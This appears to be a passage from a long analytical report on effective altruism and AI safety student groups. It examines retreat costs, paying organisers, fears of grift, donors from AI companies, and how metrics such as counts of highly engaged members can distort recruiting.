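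### Later advice on retreats and recruiting

Levin's post recommends an earlier manual by Yale's group, Yale EA's *Yale Retreat Handover Doc*. It reports that retreats seemed to make members more dedicated, but notes that the group had tried too few variations to compare methods. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) also taught organisers at retreats. Its *About this retreat* offered free travel, room and board for a January 2024 event in Oxford, aimed at people who were new to organising and really excited about EA.

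*Insights and Best Practices for CEA Group Support-Funded Retreats* (Farestvedt, 2024), the fullest review, came out later that year. It drew on feedback forms from 15 retreats and interviews with 11 organisers and four guests. Farestvedt did the work as an intern and does not speak for CEA. Guests mentioned closer friendships most often and progress on career plans less often, though seven of 16 guests at two of the retreats later applied for advice from 80,000 Hours. The review suggests that members who make friends feel at home and stay, and that people who stay are more likely to do useful work. On this account, most retreats are much more like an ordinary club weekend than like the sudden conversions Levin had described.

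The groups wrote their own forms and generally handed them out on the last day, before guests had time to reflect. People who had disliked a retreat were also unlikely to be among the four guests interviewed. The review advises organisers to set a clear aim, make a cheap venue cosy and let guests join in as much as they like. It also recommends ending with a definite, low-commitment next step, such as time to apply to 80,000 Hours.

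CEA's general advice is gentler than Levin's was. In *Some advice the CEA groups team gives to new university group organizers*, McCurdy and CEA Groups Team (2022) told organisers to be honest and humble, avoid being too salesy, and accept that some people will disagree. They also told them to focus on the most engaged members. Banerjee had done something similar at Columbia, but he selected people by their cause, which CEA didn't recommend.

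The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Framing Outreach*, still online in 2026, calls outreach "an invitation, not … persuasion" and favours a small, dedicated group over hundreds of people with a vague idea of EA. It also recommends a "crunch time" that starts before term, and says an application deadline in the first two weeks "forces people to commit before things get busy". The pressure is mild, and an early push frees organisers for other work during the rest of the term. But the deadline is meant to get students to commit before they have other plans, which is hard to reconcile with calling outreach an invitation.

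AI safety groups have newer guides of their own. *AI Safety University Organizing* collects the opinions of organisers at 13 groups on 27 questions of strategy, and presents them as rough early views. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* reports that the group regretted asking students halfway through a course to find extra time for a project. It concludes that the group should have made the project compulsory and announced it at the start, which would have been slightly more open with students.

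Much of the advice now comes in person. *Start an AI Safety Group with the Pathfinder Fellowship* promises organisers a mentor who will share "tried-and-tested advice", and Kairos' *Apply to be a mentor for Pathfinder (Fall '26)!* (2026) sought mentors for the current term. Private mentoring suits a new organiser better than a manual, for the same reasons that one-on-ones suit Ruth, but outsiders can't see what the mentors advise.

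*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, a public guide, argues that "fieldbuilding is on a deadline" because AI will make human safety researchers largely obsolete once it can do 99% of today's fully remote jobs. It quotes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with a median date of 2027. He gave a 19% chance to 2025, 19% to 2026 and 12% to 2027, with the rest spread over later years.

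Organisers who still plan by that date should recalculate it. Removing 2025, which has passed, and scaling up the remaining probabilities in proportion moves the median to 2029. If 2026 also ends without such systems, the median moves to 2032. This isn't a proper forecast, because the abilities AI systems gained in those two years are also evidence and may well bring the date closer again. But a student who hears "2027" from her organiser this autumn should ask when the forecaster last gave that date.

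## What was spent on retreats, travel and pay

A few years before Levin recommended retreats, most groups could not have paid for them. In *EA and the current funding situation*, MacAskill (2022) recalled that CEA's first office was a badly lit basement in an estate agent's. About a dozen people worked there on starting salaries of £15,000 and ate baguettes and hummus for lunch. CEA could pay them only because MacAskill had lent it his life savings of £7,000. By May 2022, when MacAskill wrote this, Bankman-Fried had an estimated fortune of $24 billion and intended to give nearly all of it away.

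### What groups bought

Rosenfeld (2022), in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, remembered meetings where members bonded over their discomfort at spending money in fancy restaurants. By 2022, groups were paying for weekly restaurant dinners, giving away books, flying students to conferences and taking them on free retreats. A visitor programme also ran in the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters. Rosenfeld thought most of this spending was probably good value.

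An organiser at Tufts University, near Boston, compared the costs of two ways of teaching the same material. A weekly introductory fellowship for 12 to 14 students cost about $1,800 for books, meals and a few socials, or roughly $140 a student. The organiser instead took eight students to a house on the Maine coast for four days, which cost about $9,000, or $1,125 a student. The trip took about 230 hours of organisers' and visiting professionals' time, compared with 92 for the weekly course.

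The retreat wasn't necessarily worse value than a weekly course. The organiser estimated that 2 to 10% of students stay involved after a weekly course, which works out at $1,300 to $7,500 for each one who stays. Four retreat guests were still involved soon afterwards, at a cost of $2,250 each. But the organiser had invited most of the guests individually, choosing people who already seemed thoughtful or excited about EA, and they would probably have been more likely than average to stay involved after a weekly course too.

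The organiser advised others not to advertise retreats on posters or mailing lists, partly because retreats can look extravagant and partly because the university might not allow them. Ruth would therefore hear about a retreat from someone keen for her to come, and friends who might have questioned it would be less likely to hear of it.

Conferences cost more in total. OllieBase and Labenz (2024) reported in *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA Events Team activities* that each EA Global in 2022 and 2023 cost $2 million to $3.6 million, or $1,500 to $2,500 a person. Rosenfeld estimated that about $5,000 given to the best global health charities saves a life. By that estimate, hosting two or three attendees cost about as much as saving a life, a comparison that EA groups teach their members to make.

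### How the spending looked

People asked Rosenfeld whether his transatlantic flights were a good use of EA money, and whether sending privileged students to an Airbnb for the weekend was really the most effective way to spend it. He answered such questions more often than objections to EA's ideas. Some of the questions came from committed members, and he worried that the spending would put off the people who took altruism most seriously.

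Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, replied that he had the opposite reaction when he first got involved. The movement seemed reluctant to pay for retreats, dinners and staff even when, by its own calculations, the spending was worthwhile. He saw this as some evidence that many members were behaving as they thought an altruist should, without working out what would do the most good. Ben West, another commenter, said that when he was hiring, candidates more often asked why the salary wasn't higher, if the work was so important, than why it was so high.

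These are anecdotes, like Rosenfeld's, and each man heard mostly from people close enough to the movement to comment. One commenter thought that years of frugality had already filtered out people who disliked it, so the movement's members would underestimate how many such people there were outside it.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, accepted that living cheaply had been a good signal of altruism because it was hard to fake, but he thought it had also done harm. Groups refused to pay for a bigger table at a student fair even when it would have brought more sign-ups, members felt guilty and burned out, and people with children or little money stayed away. He wanted other hard-to-fake signals, such as giving away a tenth of one's income, which someone can do without being frugal in everything else.

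MacAskill agreed that the movement had to stop selecting for people who would live on rice and beans, but he thought many of the complaints came from avoidable mistakes, such as joking about money or choosing luxurious surroundings. People complained about the grand venue of one organisation's conference, although it was comparatively cheap because a charitable foundation owned it. Critics made similar objections to Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford bought for events by the charity that then housed CEA. Whether buying a house is cheaper than hiring venues depends on how often people use it.

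### The student with a paid role

Rosenfeld also worried about how the money affected people's thinking. He imagined a first-year student who reads a free book, becomes curious and finds that starting a longtermist group will bring her pay, flights and "all the resources you could possibly make use of", which no other student society can match. He asked how much time she would spend examining longtermism, and how likely she would be to walk away if she had doubts. Several organisers had told him they weren't convinced of longtermism but followed the money anyway. He had also heard people, perhaps joking, discuss whether to pretend to be EAs for a free trip.

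Hubinger's defence doesn't answer this, because a student may admire a movement for spending boldly and still find it harder to doubt its views once it pays her. This can happen without anyone intending to manipulate her. The offer passes the openness test because she knows she is being paid, but she can't leave without losing something. Pay would also attract people to a weak cause as readily as to a strong one. She would find the effect on her judgement hard to notice. Rosenfeld thought his friends in finance were deceiving themselves when they said they worked at Goldman Sachs to improve the world, and he expected people in longtermist careers to find it just as hard to notice if they were wrong.

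He made few firm proposals, and most would cost little. Funders could say plainly that a travel grant doesn't depend on agreeing with them. Groups could publish rough cost-benefit estimates for retreats and socials. They could also explain why an activity matters and offer to cover costs that would otherwise keep someone away, instead of announcing that rich people will pay students to do it. He added that someone who had taken a grant might find it harder to publish criticism like his.

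### Grift

Ben Kuhn thought in May 2022 that both of these worries missed the biggest danger, because they assumed that the people taking the money meant well. He expected easy money to attract grifters, people who fake a commitment to get money or power. A movement that lost half its funds to them would still do half as much good, which might not be a disaster. But Kuhn thought their share would keep growing, because grifters put their own advancement first and so tend to get promoted over sincere colleagues. They also prefer to work with people who won't expose them, and they control what their superiors hear. He expected a movement without countermeasures to end up close to 100% grift.

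He drew his model mostly from large companies and had little evidence about EA. He had heard second-hand that newcomers could get free things by saying a few of the right words, and he knew of one person with substantial funding whose project was a poor fit for the donors' stated aims, though he thought it would do a lot of good. Another post from that spring, *The Vultures Are Circling*, complained about online groups that shared tricks for winning grants and about the Atlas Fellowship's unconditional $50,000 scholarship.

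Commenters replied to Kuhn that most applicants still failed to get money, and MacAskill said the FTX Future Fund had rejected over 95% of applications in its open call. One commenter pointed out that hardly anyone thinks of themselves as a grifter. Another was more worried that, of ten sincere members, the one most willing to charm people would gain the most influence. The second concern better describes what can go wrong in a student group, where the rewards are friends, introductions and a trip to San Francisco. The worry about grifters also focused on people asking for money, but the movement's worst fraud, which came to light six months later, was committed by a donor.

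### A $200 retreat and a $100 million donor

MacAskill listed more risks than Rosenfeld or Kuhn did. He warned that money could lead people to believe whatever won grants, make those who were turned down resentful, and keep mediocre projects going. But he thought the movement was more likely to fail by doing too little, because people get blamed for bad projects but not for failing to start good ones. He called the right attitude "judicious ambition".

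He supported this with a calculation about retreats. Suppose an introductory retreat costs $200 a person. If it has more than a one in 500,000 chance of inspiring the guest to earn and give away $100 million, the expected donation is larger than the cost:

$100,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = $200

MacAskill thought the real chance was orders of magnitude higher, given the successes "both from FTX and outside of that". He added that a group should still choose the cheaper of two equally good retreats, and that too much spending could send the wrong message.

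The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the possibility that a retreat does harm. The same retreat might inspire someone who makes a fortune, commits fraud and damages everyone associated with him, as MacAskill's most important example of success turned out to do. If the retreat is as likely to produce a fraudster as an honest donor, and the fraud does more than $100 million of damage, the retreat loses money on average.

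Another of MacAskill's estimates shows how much the case for spending relied on Bankman-Fried. Toby Ord, a founder of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give away a tenth of their income, had once valued each new pledge at about $70,000. MacAskill remembered people calling this too optimistic. He now suggested counting only Bankman-Fried's fortune, which would make each of the 7,000 members' pledges worth about $2 million. But the Future Fund had awarded only about $150 million to $200 million when FTX collapsed, according to a later commenter, and recipients had to return some of it. By MacAskill's method, that makes each pledge worth $21,000 to $29,000. This leaves out Bankman-Fried's other gifts and those of every other member, so it doesn't refute Ord's estimate, but it does show that the value of one donor's shares is a poor guide to what a pledge is worth.

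### Paying student organisers

In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, Banerjee called his own pay for running Columbia's group "outrageous" without giving the amount. In late 2024, Open Philanthropy's fellowship for organisers listed undergraduate pay of $21 to $27 an hour in the United States and £15 to £19 in Britain, somewhat less than its earlier rates. An undergraduate paid $24 an hour for ten hours a week would earn $3,360 over a 14-week term.

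Banerjee argued that students run almost every other club without pay, and that reporters at a campus newspaper would enjoy finding out what he earned. The money hadn't made him take the job more seriously, and he suspected the same was true of others. He thought most organisers came from wealthy families and didn't need the money. He proposed paying according to need, or cutting the rate to about $15 an hour if a survey of past recipients showed that pay helped somewhat, and ending pay if it made no difference.

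A commenter was more worried about how pay affects organisers' beliefs. If organisers expect more money for promoting AI safety than for promoting EA in general, they may sincerely come to favour AI safety, because it is uncomfortable to argue every week for something they doubt. Many later take jobs in the movement, so the bias could accumulate. The commenter advised erring on the side of paying too little.

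There was a case for paying organisers. McCurdy, who had worked several part-time jobs at university, said that pay had let her spend the time on her group. She turned it down in her last semester, when she no longer needed it. She agreed in principle with paying by need but said that CEA found need hard to track. CEA had instead given stipends only to organisers who asked for them. It also held back part of the money until the end of the semester to check that they had done what it required, and it was considering ending stipends altogether. Having to ask favours students who need the money, but it also favours those who are comfortable asking.

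Open Philanthropy then settled most of the argument in 2024 by announcing that it would stop paying undergraduate organisers and hand its funding of EA groups over to CEA. It concluded that pay had made a real but modest difference to what organisers did, and that few other student groups paid undergraduates. It also argued that organisers already had to explain unusual ideas and shouldn't have to defend their wages too. The announcement cited the post by Rosenfeld, who had by then joined Open Philanthropy's staff. Open Philanthropy called the decision difficult and kept paying for food, retreats and sometimes offices.

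One commenter thought the decision would damage the movement's reputation more than the pay had, because a club that teaches cost-effectiveness would now have to tell students that it could do more good by paying its organisers but feared students would misunderstand. Another replied that the club's main purpose is to attract altruistic people, so anything that weakens its altruistic appeal is a drawback. The second argument is stronger for student groups, whose newcomers can't yet judge whether a stipend is good value. A third commenter wanted an exception for students in financial need, because running a group helps people get EA jobs and students who have to earn money would lose that chance.

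The rule is still in place, and Kairos offers wages only to graduate students. A first-year who starts a club this autumn is therefore not in quite the position Rosenfeld described. The larger sums now come later, in research fellowships such as Anthropic's. Paying researchers is normal, but a student who hopes to win a fellowship still has a financial reason not to look too hard for flaws in the case for AI risk.

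### Retreats compared with conferences

Ollie Base, who ran CEA's support for community events, compared the cost-effectiveness of seven retreats with that of EAGx conferences, all held in the second half of 2022 (*Which CEA-funded community-building events are cost-effective?*, 2023). He surveyed about 500 attendees three to eight months after the events.

Base counted the "connections" each guest made, meaning people the guest would now feel comfortable asking for a favour. He also scored written accounts of what the event had led to, giving 50 points for a new project in an EA cause area, 20 for a job or internship and 10 for a shift of focus to such a cause. He then adjusted the totals for how much would have happened without CEA's money.

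Guests reported about 7.1 connections each at conferences and 6.8 at retreats. The retreats cost $1,573 a person, including staff and organisers' time, and the conferences $880. Counting only the connections that CEA could take credit for, each one cost about $310 at a retreat and $152 at a conference. Conferences were 1.4 to 2.1 times as cost-effective across the three measures used, and the analyst was about 75% confident that they were better value.

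The result depends heavily on his judgement. When he followed a commenter's suggestion and removed the influence of the highest-scoring outcomes, the cost per point became nearly equal, at $1,639 for conferences and $1,724 for retreats. Part of the original gap came from his estimate that 35% of the retreats' value would have occurred anyway, compared with 16% for conferences. People who had very bad experiences may not have answered the survey, and his points don't measure whether someone changed cause for good reasons.

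Most of the seven retreats were for group organisers or professionals, so they provide little evidence about a weekend for newcomers. But they do weaken one part of Levin's case. Base had also expected retreats to produce deeper and more useful friendships, but guests at both kinds of event reported about three connections that might speed up their careers.

The strongest objection was that Base's retreats were unusually expensive. EA Netherlands had run four retreats, and the most expensive of the first three cost €260 a person, excluding staff time. Guests made an average of 4.6 connections, fewer than in Base's sample, but each connection cost at most about €57. Base accepted that "keep retreats cheap" was another reasonable conclusion. A commenter recalled that guests used to pay part of the cost, with help for those who couldn't afford it, and wanted groups to try this again. This would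 also ease the worry about obligation, since guests who paid would owe the organisers less.

*Against (most) community retreats (FBB #12)*, a post on the Fieldbuilding Blog, revived the argument and recommended one-day summits for 60 to 200 people instead. It argues that a typical retreat pays for about 20 guests, of whom only a couple are committed and skilled enough to move into an important job. Groups can't easily be more selective, because turning local members away would be awkward.

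Replies to the post included newer prices. One commenter used figures from Farestvedt's review of CEA-funded retreats to calculate a median of $137 a person for university groups. The figures below come from different events and don't all cover the same costs.

| Event | Cost per person | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly introductory course at Tufts | About $140 | Books, meals and socials |
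| Four-day retreat in Maine | $1,125 | The organiser's bill for eight students |
| Seven CEA-funded retreats, late 2022 | $1,573 | Funding plus staff and organisers' time |
| EAGx conferences, late 2022 | $880 | Funding plus staff and organisers' time |
| EAGx online conference, 2022 | $50–80 | Depends on whether people who barely attended count |
| Median university retreat | $137 | CEA's funding; some groups added their own |
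| Median city or national retreat | $214 | CEA's funding; some groups added their own |
| Retreat for 65 people in France, 2025 | €156 | Includes the organiser's time |

The typical university retreat thus costs CEA about as much per student as the weekly course at Tufts cost. If so, expense is no longer a good reason to object to such retreats, and the remaining objections are about what happens at them.

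In reply to the post, Base said that conferences have become cheaper too, and that he still favours larger events for helping many people whom the organisers don't know well. Nobody had a figure for the cost of a summit. Guests who travel to one may also have to pay for two nights in a hotel, which would not appear in a comparison of organisers' budgets.

Another commenter thought retreats and conferences might work better together, because a student who feels like an impostor might be too shy to approach anyone at a conference until friends from a retreat had given her confidence. To test this, the commenter suggested randomly choosing among suitable applicants for several retreats and comparing those who got places with those who didn't. The blogger liked the idea but doubted there would be enough people for a clear result. Such a trial would also provide the comparison group that Levin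 lacked.

### Money from AI companies

The 2022 argument about EA funding stopped when FTX collapsed. It resumed in December 2025 with *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, because many employees of AI companies know EA and intend to give to its causes, and Anthropic employees might soon be able to sell their shares. The post discusses how sudden wealth affects a community whose members are used to trusting each other. One commenter thought the discussion was premature because the money might never arrive, and said a careful billionaire would run a foundation rather than hand money out through the community as Bankman-Fried had.

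In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, abrahamrowe (2026) also recalled feeling "kind of gross" at the height of FTX's giving, when he thought the movement had lowered its standards. He had drafted a critical post about six months before FTX collapsed and regretted not publishing it.

The source of the money is also a problem for AI safety groups. A commenter on the December post pointed out that donors who still work at an AI company, or hold its shares, have a financial interest in the questions their grants would help to answer. Organisations might avoid supporting a pause in AI development so as not to annoy these donors. The commenter suggested that organisations publish how much they receive from such donors and limit the share they accept, and considered this problem more serious than a student feigning interest to get a free trip. A student group could do the same on a smaller scale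 by telling newcomers who pays for the pizza and whether that donor has a financial stake in AI companies.

Fundraisers are now courting the donors too. In *Incoming money, integrity, and collective action problems*, ElliotTep (2026) complained of fundraisers who ask to meet for advice when they want money, or who describe a project to suit the donor's values instead of stating its real aim. He asked them to say what they want, make it easy to refuse, and leave most approaches to donors to a few specialist funds. A commenter noted that he works for an organisation that recommends such funds, so he would benefit if others stopped asking. Rowe argued in the same discussion that the people running the existing funds think too much alike for those funds to control most of the money.

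ElliotTep's rules on honesty don't depend on that dispute, and they would suit student recruiting just as well. Newly rich engineers soon learn that people who invite them for coffee want something, while first-year students have had much less practice at recognizing this.

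## Conversion metrics and what they reward

Funders who pay for dinners, retreats and organisers' time want to know what their money achieved. Nobody can measure how much safer AI became because one student came to one meeting, so funders count earlier results, such as attendance, finished courses, committed members and new careers. Organisers who know which results their funder counts can tell what will help them get the next grant.

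### What CEA has counted

In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) began using its Community Building Grants to pay people to run local EA groups. CEA (2018) reported 22 offers worth $623,000. It said that in the first year it would mainly count group members who applied for internships or graduate programmes in "priority areas" and got at least as far as an interview. After that it would count members who went to work in those areas. CEA started from the careers that 80,000 Hours recommended and broadened the list somewhat.

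An organiser who helped a final-year student get an interview in May could have reported it. If she had spent the same hours helping a second-year student decide that it was too early to choose, she would have had to ask for credit separately. CEA allowed such requests, and staff would judge them case by case.

University organisers more often heard about highly engaged EAs, or HEAs. In a quarterly update, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) defined them as people who care impartially about others, think "very carefully" about how best to help, and take significant action. *A model for engagement growth in universities*, an organiser's advice on producing more HEAs, uses the term roughly for people who "dedicate most of their energy to EA cause areas". Only CEA's definition requires careful thinking. A student who works on AI safety every evening because her friends do would be an HEA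 under the organiser's definition. Applying CEA's definition would mean finding out how she reached her views, which is much harder than noticing that she attends every event.

Organisers also disagreed about whether engagement was the goal. *We need more discussion and clarity on how university groups create value* (2022) says that people confuse highly engaged people with highly impactful ones, and that groups don't know which they are supposed to produce. A medical student who takes one course, goes into pandemic planning and never attends another meeting may have a large impact without being engaged at all.

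The abbreviation HEA has become less common. A commenter in *sofiiaf's quick takes* on the EA Forum thought that plenty of people quite involved in EA wouldn't recognise it. But CEA still counts HEAs in student groups, along with attendance and completed courses. Its growth report for 2025 covers the groups in its general support programme and a few universities in a pilot with closer support.

| Student groups | 2024 | 2025 | Growth as published | Growth from the counts |
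|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory events, general programme | About 1,000 | About 1,500 | 50% | 50% |
| Introductory events, pilot | 205 | 638 | 211% | 211% |
| Finished the introductory course, general programme | About 650 | About 700 | 9% | 8% |
| Finished the introductory course, pilot | 113 | 235 | 209% | 108% |
| HEAs, general programme | About 200 | About 275 | 135% | 38% |
| HEAs, pilot | 36 | 84 | 233% | 133% |

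In three rows, Li and colleagues seem to have given the 2025 figure as a percentage of the 2024 figure and called it growth. This looks like an innocent mistake, since the same table gives the raw counts, and it barely affects the totals because student groups are a small part of them. But it greatly overstates the growth in HEAs, which a donor to student groups would probably look at first.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program* describes a vision in which, by 2027, at least eight highly engaged members graduate from each group every year. Numbers this small depend a good deal on luck. If a group produces eight a year on average, and one student's decision doesn't affect another's, it will produce seven or fewer in about 45% of years. The organiser may have done nothing wrong in those years, but if she has only six highly engaged graduating students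 in March, she has a reason to press the two others who are closest to joining them.

Some metrics give organisers no reason to press for agreement. Commenting on the growth report, James Herbert of EA Netherlands calculated that each of the 87 people who finished its introductory course had cost about €149 in teaching and direct advertising, or €471 with general publicity included. He took the method from commercial marketing, but it counts a student who finishes the course and rejects EA the same as one who is converted. An organiser who wants high completion numbers therefore has a reason to answer sceptics well enough that they come back the next week.

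### How a plan turns into a number

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, Hawking applies it to HEAs. Leaders of the movement imagined a larger community with many more committed people, and assumed these people would reason well, cooperate and pass on the ideas accurately. By the time the plan reached a second-year student, it was only to make other people enthusiastic, judging success by the number of HEAs at the end of the year. Some of these organisers had known about EA for less than a year, so they were poorly placed to work out the missing parts themselves.

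This can happen without anyone being cynical. Leaders need a short instruction that volunteers can follow, and volunteers reasonably take it literally. Hawking also points out that committed people are much easier to identify than mildly interested ones. Hawking doesn't know whether one EA in government is worth more than a hundred civil servants who have thought about the ideas and will take a phone call, but an organiser can easily put the one EA in a grant report.

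People who were put off are harder still to count. Someone who walks out of an introductory talk may tell her most altruistic friends that the group is a cult, and the organiser will almost never hear of it. Her friends then stay away, and no attendance list shows that they might have come. Hawking asks readers to imagine that student groups are driving away the people EA most needs, and to consider whether anything would look different. It might not, so good numbers and a lack of complaints are poor evidence that this isn't happening, though that doesn't show that it is. Hawking wants the movement to pay to find out, and to drop the matter if the problem turns out to be small.

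Fast methods also spread. Hawking imagines an approach that makes ten HEAs a year, two of whom become organisers who use the same approach. If each organiser stops after a year, there will be sixteen of them after four years, while a slower method that produces one successor a year will still have one organiser. Most organisers could then be using the faster method, whether or not its recruits were better.

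### Two invented groups

Suppose that two student groups each bring 100 people to an introductory talk. The figures are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Came to the talk | 100 | 100 |
| HEAs at the end of the year | 12 | 7 |
| Of these, still involved two years later | 4 | 5 |
| Put off by the group | 40 | 10 |

A funder who sees only the HEA count will rank A above B. Two years later, B has one more remaining member than A, and thirty fewer people have a reason to warn their friends about B than about A.

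The mistake grows if the funder recommends A's methods to everyone. Five groups like A and five like B together make 95 HEAs, keep 45 of them and put off 250 people. If all ten copy A, they make 120 HEAs, keep 40 and put off 400 people. The reported total rises by 26%, while the number of people who stay falls by 11%.

People who drift away from a group may still do good, and some of A's eight lapsed members may have kept their new jobs or continued to donate. If each lapsed member counts for half as much as one who stayed, A scores 8 and B scores 6, so the funder was right. But some of the people whom the groups put off might otherwise have joined later, as Hawking did after years of staying away. If that is true of one in ten, A has lost four members and B has lost one, which leaves A with 4 and B with 5. A funder who has only the HEA count can't make either adjustment.

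### Besceli's second thoughts

In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism foresaw some of this, warning that its career measure might lead organisers to push members towards priority jobs that didn't suit them. It also warned that organisers might come to believe career changes mattered most and stop questioning the measure, even when they had evidence against it. It hoped to avoid these problems by giving credit for other results afterwards and requiring grantees to represent EA well.

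Harri Besceli interviewed the applicants that year and then managed the programme. In May 2026, writing as hbesceli, he called this way of judging groups a mistake because it gave organisers a stake in what they advised. He believes funders still commonly judge groups this way, but he doesn't know for sure.

He blames part of the problem on startup habits. CEA and 80,000 Hours both went through Y Combinator, a programme for new companies, and EA organisers learned to talk about users, funnels and scaling. A company can count its revenue, which is close to what it wants, but nobody has a comparable figure for doing the most good. He argues that if organisers already know where the funnel should take people, the question of how to do the most good is no longer open for a student who enters it. He considers counts of engagement less distorting than counts of careers, though it isn't always best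 for a person to become more involved.

Tristan Katz replied that EA was always about both asking how to do the most good and acting on the answer. He sees career changes as one of the results EA exists to produce, so he thinks CEA is right to encourage them. His reply is good when the student could defend the change herself. But a success story about a student's new job rarely shows whether she or her organiser chose the work.

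Another commenter, who had worked at CEA for eight months, agreed with hbesceli that career changes shouldn't be the only measure that matters. The commenter noted that jobs at EA organisations are hard to get, and tells mentees that such a job is only one of many ways to use EA ideas. A student who takes that advice and does good work in an ordinary hospital may add nothing to her group's conversion metrics.

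Someone else worried that the rest of EA could become a recruiting pipeline for Anthropic, and called this another reason not to judge student groups by job placements. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's jobs are a tiny share of those 80,000 Hours recommends. The worry matters more for AI safety groups, because people in the field disagree about whether it is good to work at companies that build advanced AI, and a funder who counts such a job as a success is taking a side in that disagreement.

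### CEA's reply

McCurdy, who then led CEA's work on growth, replied to Besceli that "a question that never gets acted on doesn't help anyone". She thought CEA needed measures to know whether people were acting on the ideas, but accepted that every measure has drawbacks and can become a target. She saw real downsides both to emphasizing growth more and to emphasizing it less, and asked people to send any evidence that CEA was harming the community's health.

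This is a reasonable position. Without counts, a funder may back the organisers it likes best, and a failing group can carry on for years. But her request for evidence runs into Hawking's difficulty. The people with the most relevant evidence have left and don't read the EA Forum, so CEA would have to ask them.

In *Growing requires growth*, McCurdy (2026) writes that the possible measures overwhelmed her at first, because all of them left out so much. She decided that slightly imperfect goals were better than none, provided CEA also had safeguards and a plan to improve the goals. Some CEA teams had previously been content to reach about 80% of their goals. She introduced "must-hit" targets, for which staff should be ready to "run through walls". Halfway through 2025, she wasn't sure CEA would reach its growth targets, and she used a team retreat to refocus everyone on them.

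She moved much of the staff time in the team that supports EA groups to the growth project, and she acknowledges that "the Groups team suffered". She still endorses the decision because the project shaped priorities across CEA. But organisers got less of the individual support that might have helped them recruit well, in a year when the published numbers for student groups went up.

The safeguards are four principles with the initials GROW. The first, "Greater than Numbers", puts real-world impact ahead of targets. As an example, CEA says it held back publicity for its board of job and training opportunities because it didn't think the service was ready, although more visitors would have raised its figures.

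Under the second principle, "Reach and Progress", staff should bring in new people and help those who are interested become more involved. Li and colleagues give the example of mentors who encourage committed group members to apply to EA Global. Attendance at EA Global is also the main thing CEA counts in its "committing to impact" tier. Li and colleagues acknowledge that going to a conference doesn't amount to commitment, but use it because the admissions standard selects for people of roughly that kind. But the more mentors encourage students to go, the weaker their attendance is as evidence of how committed they already were.

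CEA's results for 2025 show that attendance at EA Global rose by 28%. According to Li and colleagues, moving the East Coast conference to New York and sending more emails were among the most successful steps. Both are honest ways to fill a conference, and CEA kept its admissions standard. But the number of people "committing to impact" rose partly because a conference moved to a more convenient city.

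The other principles encourage experiments and cooperation between teams. CEA also tracks what people at its events say they have done as a result. In *Building sustainable momentum*, Zach (Zachary Robinson, CEA's chief executive) and Oscar (2026) set a goal of 10 to 15% growth in every tier for 2026. They chose a rate below 2025's so that staff have time to improve the programmes first. Zach and Oscar accept that CEA still needs better evaluation to judge its cost-effectiveness, and CEA has hired a director to develop this.

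They also treat growth as one of the clearest signals that EA is worth listening to. Besceli objects that the clearest signal should be that EA has true and valuable things to say. Many mistaken movements have grown. Staff who believe that growth will restore EA's reputation have another reason to want higher numbers, whether or not the new members reason well.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) leaves the grants that Besceli ran out of its growth figures, because Li and colleagues considered the data too poor. According to CEA's *Transitioning the Community Building Grants program*, EA Funds, a grant-making arm of CEA, is taking over judging the grants in 2026, with no other change to the process. CEA warns that organisers will have less contact with the people who judge their grants, and so less idea of how they decide. Organisers who have to guess may well emphasise jobs, which are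 easy to report.

### Numbers from AI safety programmes

Programmes that support AI safety groups publish similar figures. Kairos, for example, counts organisers, applications and jobs.

Applications are the weakest of these as a sign of success, because the total includes people who have no chance of getting in.

The count of about 80 full-time jobs is a considerably better measure. An organiser can persuade a student to call herself committed, but someone outside the programme has to decide to hire her. But the count is taken at hiring, so anyone who regrets the choice and leaves after a year remains among the 80 unless Kairos follows up.

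Kairos also estimates how quickly its most promising participants start doing useful work. Speed is valuable if time is short, but it would make a bad target because the easiest way for an organiser to increase it is to discourage students from taking time to think.

Support programmes also ask organisers how satisfied they are. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) reported that its programme reached 189 organisers in 34 countries in 2024, and that their average score for how likely they were to recommend it was 9.1. The score is some evidence that the mentoring was useful, but it doesn't measure what the students they recruited thought, since CEA asked only the organisers.

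### What else they could count

A funder could count how many people stay, but CEA's yearly tiers don't measure this. The 84 HEAs in the pilot groups in 2025 could include all 36 from the year before or none of them. McCurdy lists tracking people through CEA's programmes among the remaining gaps. Ollie Base's follow-up survey of people who had been to retreats and conferences came closer to measuring retention, but it was one study of a few events.

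Giving What We Can makes a different correction, for what people would have given anyway. In 2025, 151 people at CEA's conferences pledged a tenth of their income and 205 made trial pledges. Giving What We Can counts a trial pledge as a tenth of a full one, which brings the total to 171.5 pledges. It estimates that each full pledge leads to $15,000 of extra giving over its lifetime, so the total is worth about $2.6 million. Zach and Oscar add that CEA hasn't worked out how much of this it can take credit for. The estimate may be wrong, but excitement at a conference can't inflate it as easily as a plain count of pledges, because the $15,000 is meant to cover only giving that the pledge causes.

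Understanding is harder to measure. CEA has tested it in interviews with organisers who want support. Besceli doubts that anyone can test it reliably in large numbers of people, because someone who works at the right organisation, has read the right books and uses the right words can appear to understand. An interviewer can press her on her reasons, but doing this for every member takes time, whereas counting HEAs takes almost none.

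Hawking suggested offering pizza in exchange for the opinions of people who dropped out of the introductory course. Hawking thought groups should ask everyone, not only the students who had seemed promising, because anyone can put off a friend. Group A put off forty people, and talking to all of them at $10 each would cost $400, about a third of the price of one student's place on the four-day retreat in Maine. Some would refuse and others would soften their criticism to be polite, so the answers would understate the problem.

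Success stories are much easier to collect. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) included some in a 2023 update, taken from an internal channel where staff share examples of people its programmes had helped to do more good. In their report for 2025, Li and colleagues name newcomers' bad experiences as one of the risks of growth that CEA tries to reduce, but they don't say how many people had one.

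## What surveys say about students who joined, left or stayed away

Unlike volunteered stories, a survey can show how common bad experiences are, but only if it reaches the people who had them. Most surveys of EA recruiting have gone to people who were still involved in EA.

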